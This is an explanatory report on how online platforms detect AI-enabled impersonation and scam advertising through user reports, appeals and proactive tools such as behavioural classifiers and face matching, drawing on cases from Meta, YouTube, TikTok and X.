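# User Reports and Proactive Detection as Ways to Catch AI-Enabled Impersonation on Online Platforms

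## What counts as impersonation, and the two ways of catching it

Online impersonation is presenting an account, advertisement or piece of media as a real person or organisation, without authority and in a way that may mislead. It becomes AI-enabled when someone uses generative AI, software that produces realistic text, images, voices and video on request, to make the likeness, voice, profile or messages, or to run the accounts. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X catch impersonation either by responding to reports or by using their own systems to flag items before anyone reports them. Both methods depend on first deciding what counts as impersonation.

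A Canadian case shows why that decision matters. In April 2025 safety staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, noted that an account posing as the prime minister of Canada had run $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency advertisements. One internal document reads, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the remark in November 2025, in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints in full. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had removed the advertisements for other reasons. Both statements can be true, because the advertisements may well have broken another rule even though the claim to be the prime minister did not trigger a flag by itself.

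### The forms it takes

The Canadian account was a fake profile, meaning one set up under another person's identity. A hijacked account is harder to spot because the account is real. Horwitz describes a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force whose Facebook account was taken over by a hacker. The account soon displayed a fake employment badge with her face on it and a claim that she was "crypto currency certified". Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was dealing with a trusted friend. Checking the account's name or history would have found nothing wrong, since only the person using it had changed.

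An advertisement can impersonate someone by using their face, even if the account that pays for it has a name nobody recognises. The industry calls this "celeb-bait" when the person is a celebrity, and Meta (2026) announced lawsuits against advertisers in Brazil and China who had used it.

A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, a 2025 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content rulings, describes one example. In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to urge people to download a game called Plinko. The imitation of his voice claimed that average players earned more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver, and the download link led to a different game. The post drew more than 600,000 views.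 It also ran for a time as a paid advertisement, so one item can take two of these forms at once.

Brands and institutions are also impersonated, through cloned pages. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* (Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 40 Facebook pages that shared AI-generated advertisements posing as news during the 2025 Canadian election campaign. Fraudsters copied outlets such as CBC, CTV and the Toronto Sun to promote fake investment schemes. Meta blocks news on its platforms in Canada, so anything there that looked like a CBC report should have been easy to suspect.

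### Hard cases

Platforms define impersonation differently, which matters in borderline cases. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* bars people from using another's image, name or likeness "with the aim to deceive others", and from speaking in another's voice without authorisation. X's *Authenticity* (2025) likewise forbids impersonation "to deceive others". YouTube's *Impersonation policy* requires only that an unauthorised imitation may mislead viewers in a way that could harm the site's community. A reviewer looking at one post has to guess the impersonator's aim but can more easily judge the likely effect on viewers, which is a good reason to define impersonation by whether it may mislead rather than by motive.

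Parody falls outside the definition as long as the audience can tell it is parody. On X, a parody, commentary or fan account must carry a special label, use a different picture from the original's, and put a word such as "parody" or "fan" both at the start of its name and in its profile description. If an account misses one of these, X may first order it to edit its profile and suspend it only if it offends again. YouTube asks fan channels to declare themselves in the channel name or handle, and treats parody as one of several factors when it considers a removal request. Unlabelled jokes are harder to classify because regular followers understand them and strangers do not.

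People who share a name with someone famous test a different part of the definition. *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a bankruptcy lawyer whose complaint alleges that Meta disabled his Facebook pages nine times in eight years, accusing him of "impersonating a celebrity". Each time, by his account, he had to prove his identity again with scans of his driving licence and credit card and videos of his face. Meta conceded that it had disabled his account in error. People do confuse the two men, and in 2020 the state of Washington sued the lawyer in the belief that he ran Meta. But he falls outside the definition, however many people he accidentally misleads, because he presents himself as himself.

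A video can mislead viewers even when the person shown has licensed their likeness. The South Korean actor Simon Lee sold the use of his image to an AI marketing company and later found his digital double on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes as a surgeon or a gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. Lee called it a scam, but his contract kept him from getting the videos taken down, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). The videos misinformed viewers who took him for a doctor, but the use of his face was authorised. To remove them, a platform would have to rely on a rule other than one against unauthorised use of a likeness, such as a rule on health claims or false credentials. Face-matching software could correctly identify Lee, but the match would not show whether he had given permission.

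Some fake accounts don't copy a real person. In 2022 Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts whose operators posed as American soldiers in war zones and sent millions of messages a week to charm people into sending money. If an account used a real soldier's name and photographs, it was impersonation in the strict sense. If the soldier was invented, X would call him a fake persona and Meta would call the account identity misrepresentation. The victim loses the same money either way, but when the soldier is invented, there is no real soldier to recognise himself and complain.

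### "Made with AI" and "unauthorised"

Whether something is impersonation does not depend on whether it was made with AI. Lee's videos used AI with permission. The Indiana lawyer's pages involved neither AI nor impersonation, but Meta still took them down as impersonation. X's rule on fake personas covers stock and stolen photographs as well as AI-generated ones, because an ordinary picture copied from someone's page can also be used to create a fake persona. Horwitz does not report whether AI made the advertisements from the supposed prime minister, but that would not affect whether they impersonated him.

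A platform has to find out how an item was made and whether the person or organisation shown agreed to it. Most platform rules treat these as separate questions. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Of these, 25 explicitly apply their existing content rules to AI material, and 18 label it or ask users to disclose it. Only nine define AI-generated content, and their definitions differ. TikTok counts anything that machine learning generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A photograph whose background was retouched with AI could therefore count as AI content on TikTok but not on Pixiv. These counts describe published policies, which may differ from what platforms enforce.

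A video labelled as AI-generated can still be impersonation. YouTube tells creators that disclosing the use of AI "is not a free pass to impersonate". A missing label is also weak evidence that a video is authentic. Meta relies on watermarks and metadata (hidden information in the file) to label AI content. The Ronaldo video went unlabelled, and Meta told the Oversight Board that the video had no such markers and that the user had not disclosed the use of AI.

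Consent is harder to establish than origin because it usually leaves no trace in the file. In a 2026 decision on a sexualised AI imitation, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta treat any AI-generated sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign, in itself, that the person did not consent. That works because few people would agree to such an image, but it would not work for product endorsements, which celebrities routinely sell.

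### Why the written rule limits both approaches

In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated the company's policies. The other 77%, according to an internal presentation that Horwitz quotes, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job advertisements from entities falsely claiming to be major technology companies.

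The police chose a small sample, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of all scams falls outside Meta's rules. Many of the examples were also not impersonation. The sample does show that an accurate report from a credible authority can still result in no action, because the reviewer's task is to compare the item with the rule.

Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* shows how narrow the comparison can be. Insurance offers count as suspicious when they promise savings of at least 30% over conventional insurers. Job offers count when the description is vague and promises quick riches, or when the advertiser wants a fee up front. The policy has no matching line for implausibly cheap designer clothes, whereas X forbids "fraudulent discounts." It is harder to see why staff let the fake technology employers through, since Meta's public text forbids falsely claiming to represent an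 established business in an attempt to defraud. Horwitz does not explain why they did. The wording may have been different in 2024, or the posts may not have contained enough to show an attempt at fraud.

Meta further restricts who can enforce its rule against impersonating famous people. The rule is one of a group that need "additional information and/or context to enforce", so in practice only specialised teams may apply it, not the ordinary reviewers who handle most reports. Meta told the Oversight Board that someone must check that the celebrity did not really endorse the product, and that reviewers in different regions might disagree about what a fake persona is. The Board was not persuaded and concluded that Meta was probably leaving up large amounts of scam content to protect a small number of genuine endorsements, whose celebrities are likely to have other protection, such as a contact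 at the company.

That criticism seems right for the Ronaldo post, where the lips and the voice did not match. More than 50 users reported the post, but their reports did not get it removed. If an ordinary reviewer had opened it, they could not have used the famous-person rule and would have had to notice something else, such as the misleading link. Meta's worry is more convincing for subtler fakes, because a good deepfake looks like a real endorsement and the reviewer has never seen the contract that would distinguish them. Meta replied in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) that it was assessing how to enforce the rule more widely and was working on face-matching tools for its reviewers.

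Automated systems have the same problem. Engineers commonly train a classifier, a program that scores how likely an item is to belong to a class, on items that reviewers have marked as violations. If reviewers pass the fake concert tickets, the tickets become training examples of acceptable content. Meta designed its largely automated advertising review to check every advertisement before it runs, and its advertising rules forbid using a famous person's image to bait people. The Ronaldo advertisement still got through. Meta later disabled it, but that did not trigger a check of the original post, which fell under separate rules and stayed up.

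### Reports, detection and their errors

Reactive reporting is enforcement that starts when a user, victim, company or authority tells the platform about an item, as the Singapore police did. Proactive detection starts when the platform's own systems flag something nobody has reported, as Meta's advertising review is supposed to do. The names refer only to how the process starts, so software may sort the reports, and a person may make the final decision on something software found. Regulators increasingly expect both. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), called for effective "proactive and reactive measures" against scam advertisements.

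Either route can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is an honest item that the platform treats as impersonation, like the Indiana lawyer's page. A false negative is an impersonation that the platform misses, like the Ronaldo post during the months it stayed up.

Four more terms describe how often these errors happen and why:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are impersonation. If a system flags ten accounts as fake Ronaldos and eight are fake, its precision is 80%.
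- *Recall* is the share of all impersonation that gets flagged. If there were 20 fake Ronaldos on the site and the system flagged eight of them, its recall is 40%.
- *Base rate* is the share of all the items examined that are impersonation. If one new account in a thousand poses as somebody else, the base rate is 0.1%.
- *Threshold* is the score above which the platform takes a given action. Meta, by Horwitz's account, bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud.

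User reports also have precision and recall, although nobody sets a threshold for them and each user decides alone what is worth reporting. Recall is the hardest of these quantities to measure for either route, because it requires counting the impersonations that nobody caught. Precision depends on whose definition the checker applies. The Singapore list had a precision of 23% under Meta's policies, but the police would presumably have put it close to 100%, since they had listed all 146 items as scams.

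## How a user report leads to a removal, and where it fails

A user report leads to the removal of a fake only if several steps succeed. Someone has to see the item, suspect it is fake, find the reporting form and submit it. The platform's software then rates the report's urgency, and a program or a person compares the item with the rules and acts or refuses. The reporter may appeal a refusal. Even after a removal, the impersonator can open a new account. Some impersonation goes uncaught at every step, and for most steps someone has measured how much.

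### Most victims never tell the platform

In November 2025 FRA, the European Union's fundamental rights agency, added questions about online fraud to a survey of 26,453 people. Of these, 24% had at some time fallen for a message or email and paid money or handed over personal data. Much of this was impersonation. Among the victims, 25% had dealt with somebody posing as a relative or speaking for one, 24% with a false business or work contact, and 22% with a false bank employee. Only 13% of victims told the platform where the fraud took place, and 56% told no organisation, not even the police or their bank.

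The question covered a whole lifetime and included email, so 13% is only a rough guide to what happens on Facebook or TikTok. The figure also covers only people who realised they had fallen for a fraud. It excludes those who still believe the fake, and realistic AI media probably adds to their number. It also excludes users who recognised a fake at once and scrolled on, whose reports would be the most useful because they could arrive before anyone loses money.

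Some victims don't report because they expect nothing to happen. *Two in five victims of online scam adverts don't report*, a survey from about 2021 by the British consumer group Which?, asked people who had lost money through a Facebook advertisement about reporting it. Of these people, 57% thought the reporting process was straightforward, but almost a third said they hadn't reported because they didn't believe the platform would act. Among those who did report, 26% said the advertisement stayed up. That is a better result than those who stayed silent had expected, though some of the other people who reported may not have known what happened to the advertisement.

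Other victims wanted to report the advertisement but couldn't find it again, because Facebook's feed changes with every refresh. Fraudsters take advantage of this. KommAustria, the Austrian media regulator, used keyword searches to identify 634,041 scam advertisements and found that they tended to run only very briefly. *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* (McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) quotes Paul O'Brien, head of financial crime intelligence at the Bank of Ireland, as saying that advertisers run one version for a few hours and then switch to another. Victims of investment scams also take a long time to discover the loss, because a fake trading site shows them growing profits until they try to withdraw the money. By then the advertisement may be months old.

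The person in the fake may not know about it either, and can't report it until someone shows it to them. In its 2026 decision on a sexualised AI imitation, the Oversight Board also observed that private individuals often have to report such fakes of themselves, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026).

### A report that no person read

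Large platforms receive more reports than their staff can read, so software ranks them. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes a case in which the ranking decided the outcome. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album with a realistic video in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland appeared to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The video was fabricated, and on close inspection the sound did not quite match her face. The album's caption also accused her of tax evasion without evidence.

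The councillor and one other person reported the video under Meta's rules on bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and it stayed up. Both people appealed, and again no human looked at it. The second person then took the case to the Oversight Board, which accepted it on 21 May 2026, about six months after the post appeared. When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label. It decided against the label partly because few people had engaged with the video and because it was "satirical", according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*.

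On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority based this on hate speech rather than impersonation, because the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed opinions instead, and that political speech deserved more protection. The Board rejected the ground on which she had reported the video, because Meta's bullying rules protect public figures less than private people. The majority thought the deception by itself would justify only a "High Risk AI" label, although some members would have removed the video because Meta rarely applies such labels.

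The councillor knew the video was false, but her report would probably have failed even if a reviewer had opened it, because a reviewer who checked only the rule she had named would have been right to refuse. She would have needed to see that the strongest argument for removal concerned what the video said about refugees, which is a lot to expect of someone who has just found a fake of herself online. The album and video had drawn just over 5,000 views. That is a small number for Facebook, but the viewers may include many of the people whose opinion matters to a local politician.

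The Board wants Meta to prioritise AI-generated content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). That would have helped the councillor only if Meta's software had detected that the video was AI-generated or the company had believed her when she said it was.

Priority also doesn't help where the rule has a gap. In a second case, decided the same day, the Board also overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video of a female campaigner. Meta explained in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) that its rule on "unwanted manipulated imagery" does not cover a fabrication of what a person did.

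### How often platforms refuse valid reports

By 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. A document from that year gives a goal of dismissing no more than 75% of valid scam reports. Horwitz, who published both figures in a Reuters article reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, does not say whether Meta reached the goal. The estimate is three years old and covers messages from fraudsters in general, only some of whom pose as a real person. But it counts only reports that the staff considered valid, so mistaken complaints can't explain the 96%.

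In October 2024, a Canadian air force recruiter woke up to find that a hacker had locked her out of Facebook. She immediately filed several reports and heard nothing for weeks. Meanwhile, the hacker used her account to announce that she had grown rich from cryptocurrency, had bought land for a dream home and wanted her friends to have the same opportunity. Her supervisor asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police for help and learned that Meta does not usually respond to the force's reports of hacked accounts. (The force told Reuters that it regularly raises abuse with platforms, but would not discuss the case.) So the recruiter warned her friends and asked them to report the account as well.

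Dozens of people reported the account, several times each, and its owner estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. The account was still up about a month later, when Mike Lavery phoned to tell her he had lost C$40,000. By the time Meta took it offline, at least four other military colleagues had lost money. An investigator with the Edmonton police helped trace C$65,000 of the stolen money to Nigeria, but he thought the victims had little chance of recovering it. Meta declined to comment, so it is not clear whether anyone there read the reports. Because the profile itself was genuine, the best evidence that someone else was using it was the owner's word, and she was reporting from outside her own account.

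Outsiders have tested the process by reporting advertisements and counting what happened. CERT Polska (2024), Poland's national computer emergency response team, reported 122 fraudulent advertisements to Meta. It ran the test between January and November 2024 with an ordinary Facebook account, as DuckDuckGoose's *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m*, a blog post by a company that sells deepfake detection, points out. The Polish minister Krzysztof Gawkowski cited the results in an August 2026 letter to the European Commission, which The Standard's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 million* quotes, and much of the press mistook them for new figures.

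BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026) reports a larger and more recent test. The European federation of consumer groups and its members sent 893 notices about financial scam advertisements in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Test | Notices | Removed after the notice | Refused | No answer | Gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska, Meta, 2024 | 122 | 10 | 106 | 6 | not counted |
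| BEUC, Meta | 503 | 146 | 216 | 90 | 51 |
| BEUC, TikTok | 360 | 79 | 74 | 73 | 134 |
| BEUC, Google | 30 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Meta removed 8% of the advertisements the Polish team reported and 29% of those BEUC reported. The higher rate may reflect an improvement, but the advertisements differed, and a consumer organisation probably writes a clearer notice than an ordinary user does. CERT Polska (2025) kept reporting from regular accounts and found that Meta still closed most reports after seven days with the message "We did not remove the ad". Meta seems to act on a larger share of reports from officials. According to XYZ's *When automation fails*, Polish authorities reported more than 9,000 harmful advertisements to Meta in 2025, and the company ignored or rejected half.

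BEUC stressed that TikTok removed only about a fifth of the reported advertisements, but another 134 had vanished before TikTok reviewed them. If these count as successes, 59% of the reported advertisements on TikTok came down, against 39% on Meta. They should perhaps not be counted, because an advertiser who runs each version for a few hours would produce the same result without any action by the platform. Google's 30 notices are too few for a comparison. In both tests, the people who sent the notices also decided what was fraudulent. Some of the refusals may have been correct under the platforms' written rules, since a scam can fall outside them, as the Singapore police list showed.

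For a fake that many people see, these rates matter more than the low share of victims who report, because one valid report is enough if the platform acts on it. If an advertisement deceives 20 people and each reports it with the 13% probability from the FRA survey, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. If the platform acts on 29% of valid reports and judges each one independently, the chance that the advertisement comes down is about 54%. At the 4% implied by Meta's 2023 estimate, it is about 10%. The true figures are probably lower, because a platform that wrongly rejects one report of an item is likely to reject the next for the same reason. A private message to a single person has only one possible reporter, so the chance that anyone reports it is just 13%.

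### Appeals

If a platform refuses to remove reported content, users in the EU can appeal to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's media regulator has certified to settle disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. When its reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 63% when the platform had left an item up and 52% when it had taken one down.

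Appeals Centre Europe started deciding scam cases in early 2026. By the end of March it had ruled on 45 items of potential scam content that platforms had left up, and it overturned the platform's decision in 36 of them (80%). The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Appeals Centre Europe Report Points to Gaps in Social Media Scam Moderation* notes that this was the Centre's highest rate for any kind of content left up, though the sample was small. The Centre's next report covers October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlaps with the earlier one, and includes more than 1,000 such cases. The content broke the platform's own rules in 86% of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and scam content* (2026). One was a Facebook video in which a deepfake of an economic expert from Moldova promised viewers a 2,000% return.

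The Centre's findings make it harder to believe that narrow rules explain most refusals, as the Singapore police list suggested. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than those who give up, so the 86% probably overstates the share of all refusals that are wrong. It does show that platforms sometimes leave up scams that their rules already forbid.

Few disputes lead to a review of the content itself. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, initially judged more than 19,600 eligible, and could inspect the content in nearly 5,000 decisions. Its reviewers depend on platforms to supply items that are no longer public. The Centre complains in its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) that it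 asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, and it has little information about how often platforms carry them out.

Appeals are also slow compared with the harm. The councillor's video stayed on Facebook for about ten months, and removing it mattered to her even then because the lie could still have hurt her. But an advertisement that runs for one afternoon does its harm before anyone can appeal.

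### After a removal

A removal often has little effect on the impersonator. Meta told CERT Polska that it works with "strikes" and at first removes only the reported content, so the account behind it stays active. According to internal documents that Horwitz saw, Meta would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 without losing access.

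Meta did not always block advertisers that drew many user complaints. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams in the past week. Reuters checked five accounts listed in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta removed those two after Reuters asked about them.

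Advertisers can easily replace a removed advertisement. O'Brien told McNamara and colleagues that a single advertiser may now run more than 50 slightly different versions of the same advertisement. The Austrian researcher Valentine Auer told them that the fraudulent version is sometimes hidden among harmless ones. A user report covers only one version, so the reporter has to find and report the others separately unless the platform looks for copies itself.

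Auer works for a "trusted flagger", an organisation officially recognised for its expertise, whose notices platforms must prioritise under EU law. Even so, Meta accepts only 20 links per report from these organisations. Auer says that small batches of links often lead to removals within days, but that after larger ones Meta stops responding or claims the material is unavailable when it is still online. Other trusted flaggers described waits that could last a month or longer.

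### What reporters know that platforms don't

Most of the failures so far came from not using good information. The person in a fake usually knows whether they agreed to it, which analysis of the video cannot establish. The councillor knew she had never said those words, and the recruiter knew she was not the one posting about cryptocurrency. A celebrity could confirm or deny a doubtful endorsement with one message.

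Users can also report messages that platforms can't easily search. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, and the company learns what a fraudster wrote only if one of them passes it on. When a fraudster on WhatsApp poses as a relative, the victim may therefore be the only possible source of evidence. In a June 2026 Which? survey of 1,501 British adults who had lost money to fraud in the previous two years, 17% of those who had made payments named WhatsApp as the source and 28% named Facebook.

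People can also object to a completely new trick, because they only need to notice that something is wrong, whereas a classifier generally needs earlier examples of the same kind of trick. One video that reached Appeals Centre Europe told YouTube viewers to copy ChatGPT code through a link in the caption, which probably gave the scammer access to their cryptocurrency accounts.

Expert reporters can achieve far more than individual users. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes the first year's work of Debunk.org, a Lithuanian trusted flagger. Debunk.org's notices led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025, and the organisation estimates that these pages were running about 5.9 million advertisements. Reporting pages rather than individual advertisements makes the limit of 20 links per report manageable, because about 1,300 reports would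 cover all of the pages, while covering the advertisements would take almost 300,000.

Singapore's police have also moved beyond lists of single items. In September 2026 Meta credited them with helping its investigators identify whole networks of scammers, and it acted against 3.7 million accounts, according to Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026).

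Even a good report can arrive after a deepfake has spread widely. A Greek trusted flagger told McNamara and colleagues that Meta immediately removed a deepfake of a British investor when he reported it in October 2025. By then it had 12.3 million views.

### False and coordinated reports

The tests by CERT Polska and BEUC measured how often platforms reject valid reports, but not how well they resist false ones, because the testers reported only advertisements they believed to be fraudulent. A platform that removed everything users reported would have scored perfectly, even though anyone could have used its reporting system to get a rival's content removed.

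False reports can be organised. In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of false complaints against people who criticised the government. Impersonation was among their most common accusations. Many of them kept fake accounts in a target's name and then reported the target's real account as the fake. A reviewer would have found two accounts with the same name and a complaint against the real one.

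This is a good reason not to remove accounts automatically once they reach a certain number of reports. Such a rule would have protected the recruiter's friends from the hacker, but it would also have worked for the Vietnamese network. The two cases differed in who was reporting. The recruiter's friends had known her for years and were already connected to her account, and Meta could have checked that connection in its own records.

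Platforms also censor legitimate content without an organised campaign against it. *Meta mayhem*, published by the consumer group Which? in January 2026, describes how Facebook kept censoring the organisation's Scam Alerts group, which warns people about fraud. A warning that reproduces a scam advertisement looks a lot like the advertisement, so a careless report or an automatic filter could cause this error. Which? had also spent almost a year urging Meta to remove a fraudulent car-leasing firm from Instagram. The profile disappeared only after Which? and a BBC programme publicised it, and Which? doesn't know whether Meta or the scammers took it down.

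Under EU law a platform must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently file plainly unfounded ones. This deters one person from filing many false reports but does little when many people file one each. Asking reporters to prove their identity is more effective in both cases, at least when the reporter claims to be the person impersonated. But it burdens honest users such as the Indiana lawyer, and a determined fraudster can forge documents, as the hacker did with the recruiter's employment badge.

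## How platforms find impersonation before anyone reports it

Reports arrive only after someone has seen a fake and recognised it. A platform's own systems can act sooner, because they can examine an account when someone opens it and an advertisement before it runs. But software can't determine what the person in a video agreed to, so it has to use indirect evidence: how an account behaves, what it copies, whose face appears, whether AI made the media, what the text contains and where the links lead.

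### How accounts behave

For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed safety staff who had worked on advertising fraud at large platforms. The interviewees said that platforms look at an account's internet address, device, payment card, email address, age, past violations, language and spending. A classifier trained on earlier fake accounts uses these details to score how likely a new account is to be inauthentic.

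The best evidence is a direct link to an account that the platform has already removed, such as a shared device or payment card. A banned fraudster has to replace all of these to look like a new user. Some interviewees wanted platforms to refuse prepaid cards and other single-use payment methods because they make a card easy to replace. Links between accounts also help when a fake profile doesn't copy a real person. For example, a burst of new accounts from one device looks suspicious even if the soldiers in the profile pictures never existed.

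If the score is high enough, the platform can remove the account soon after its creation. For lower scores, it can send the account to a reviewer, limit its posts, freeze its payments or ask for identification. Many interviewees said that in practice platforms judge accounts when they post, and that some platforms wait for user reports before removing anything.

This caution is needed because each of these details can have an innocent explanation. People move house, families share a business account, and firms get new credit cards. In one case from the study, platforms flagged small businesses because a consultant who helped run their advertising had a record of fraud elsewhere. One such administrator won't get a large advertiser with dozens of administrators flagged, but may be enough to flag a shop with only two. The interviewees insisted that one signal is never enough.

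Hijacked accounts need a different test because their history is genuine. The platform looks for a sudden change, such as a login from a new country, a new email address or a new subject. The Canadian recruiter's account changed its subject to cryptocurrency and still stayed up for about a month. Old accounts that nobody watches are especially useful to fraudsters. One interviewee described a local politician who had obtained approval to run political advertisements and abandoned the account after the campaign. Whoever takes over such an account inherits the approval, and the account's genuine history helps it get past classifiers designed to flag suspicious new accounts.

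### Copied names, pictures and text

A platform can also compare a new account with the official accounts of well-known people and brands and score how similar they are. For names, software can count how many characters it would have to change to turn one into the other. For pictures, it can compute a short fingerprint that hardly changes when someone resizes or compresses the image, then look for a matching fingerprint elsewhere.

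Gurley and Allen's interviewees said copying is easy for impersonators but also fairly easy for platforms to spot, since the original is often on the same site. They listed typical names that impersonators use, such as a brand followed by "Services", "Solutions" or "Partner Network". But real resellers and fan clubs choose similar names, and the Indiana lawyer's real name is Mark Zuckerberg, the same as that of Meta's chief executive.

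The comparison needs a known original, so it works better for banks and footballers than for private people, who may have no verified account or no account at all. It also doesn't show which of two matching accounts is the copy. The Vietnamese network that reported its targets as impostors exploited this confusion. Creation dates would often identify the copy, but some people join a platform after their impersonator does.

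Generative AI weakens the method further because a newly generated portrait has no stolen original to match. The interviewees expected AI to let fraudsters create convincing accounts that are harder to detect than those made from copied material.

### Matching faces

Face matching can recognise a known person in a new picture because it compares only the faces. Meta uses it against scam advertisements that show celebrities. The company began with a trial of about 50,000 public figures in late 2024 and covered nearly 500,000 by September 2025.

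The process starts with enrolment. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company takes a person's profile photos from Facebook and Instagram, along with other photos they have uploaded to their profiles. Meta recommends having at least one photo of the person alone. Software then converts the face into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its visual characteristics. Engineers train such software to produce similar lists for two photos of the same person, even in different light, and dissimilar lists for photos of different people.

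The system can then compare two faces with arithmetic. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and a celebrity's was (0.6, 0.8), while a face in an advertisement produced (0.8, 0.6). One common measure of similarity multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, after each list has been scaled so that its squares add up to 1, as these already do. The score here is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, where 1 would mean identical lists. The distance between the faces is 1 minus the score, or 0.04. A stranger with the embedding (0.8, −0.6) scores 0 against the celebrity, a distance of 1. If the system accepts any distance below 0.1 as a match, it matches the face in the advertisement and rejects the stranger's. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of numbers. Meta's explanations give neither its measure nor its threshold.

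According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access to Compromised Accounts*, classifiers first review the text, images and video of each advertisement. The system compares faces only if the classifiers flag a suspected scam that shows a public figure. It then creates an embedding from the advertisement and compares it with the public figure's enrolled embedding. Meta deletes the facial data from the advertisement immediately afterwards, whether or not the faces match.

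This order limits how many people's faces Meta processes, but it also limits what face matching can find, because advertisements that the classifiers don't flag never reach that step. If the classifiers flagged 70% of celebrity scams and the software then recognised 90% of the faces in those, the system could catch at most 63% of all celebrity scams, however well the last step worked.

The last step after a match is to decide whether the advertisement is a scam, because celebrities also appear in honest ones. Meta blocks the advertisement only if it also concludes that someone is misusing the image, and it says little about how it decides. Social Media Today reports that Meta asks the celebrity, through their official profile, whether the endorsement is genuine, but Meta's own explanations don't mention this. If it happens, it is probably the most useful part of the process, since the celebrity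 knows which contracts they signed. YouTube's likeness detection also relies on the person matched, who can ask YouTube to remove the video.

Unlike most other methods, face matching still works as deepfakes improve. A forger wants viewers to recognise the celebrity, and a face that people recognise usually produces an embedding close to that of the celebrity's real face. The method is useless against a cloned voice with no face, a fake news page or an invented soldier.

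### What Meta's results show

In September 2025, Meta reported two effects of face matching. In testing, it "more than doubled" the volume of celebrity scam advertisements that Meta could detect and remove. In the first half of 2025, user reports of these advertisements fell by 22% worldwide as a share of all advertisements shown.

The doubling looks like the better evidence because it comes from a test of face matching itself. If both systems checked the same advertisements and every detection was correct, the earlier system must have caught fewer than half of the impersonations. But Meta gave no total, so recall might have risen from 5% to 11% or from 45% to 95%. Meta also did not say how many genuine endorsements the new system blocked.

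The fall in reports is harder to interpret. Social Media Today presents it as a result of face matching, but Meta attributes it to several measures, including face matching. Reports would fall if there were fewer scams, but also if people gave up on reporting or no longer recognised the fakes. Since few victims report anything to the platform, a modest change in their habits could produce a fall of this size.

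Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* put enrolment at more than 500,000 in February 2026. That is the number of people the system could protect, not the number of scams it stopped or the money it saved. When Meta announced its lawsuits that month, it didn't disclose how many advertisements the defendants had run or how many users had seen them.

Other scams do not need a celebrity. Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes advertisements for fake gun permits that used AI-generated deception and reached millions of people on Meta's platforms. Face matching cannot detect such an advertisement unless it shows an enrolled face. The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in December 2026 concern scam advertisements in general. They call for better advertiser verification and easier reporting, according to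 *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### Consent to face matching

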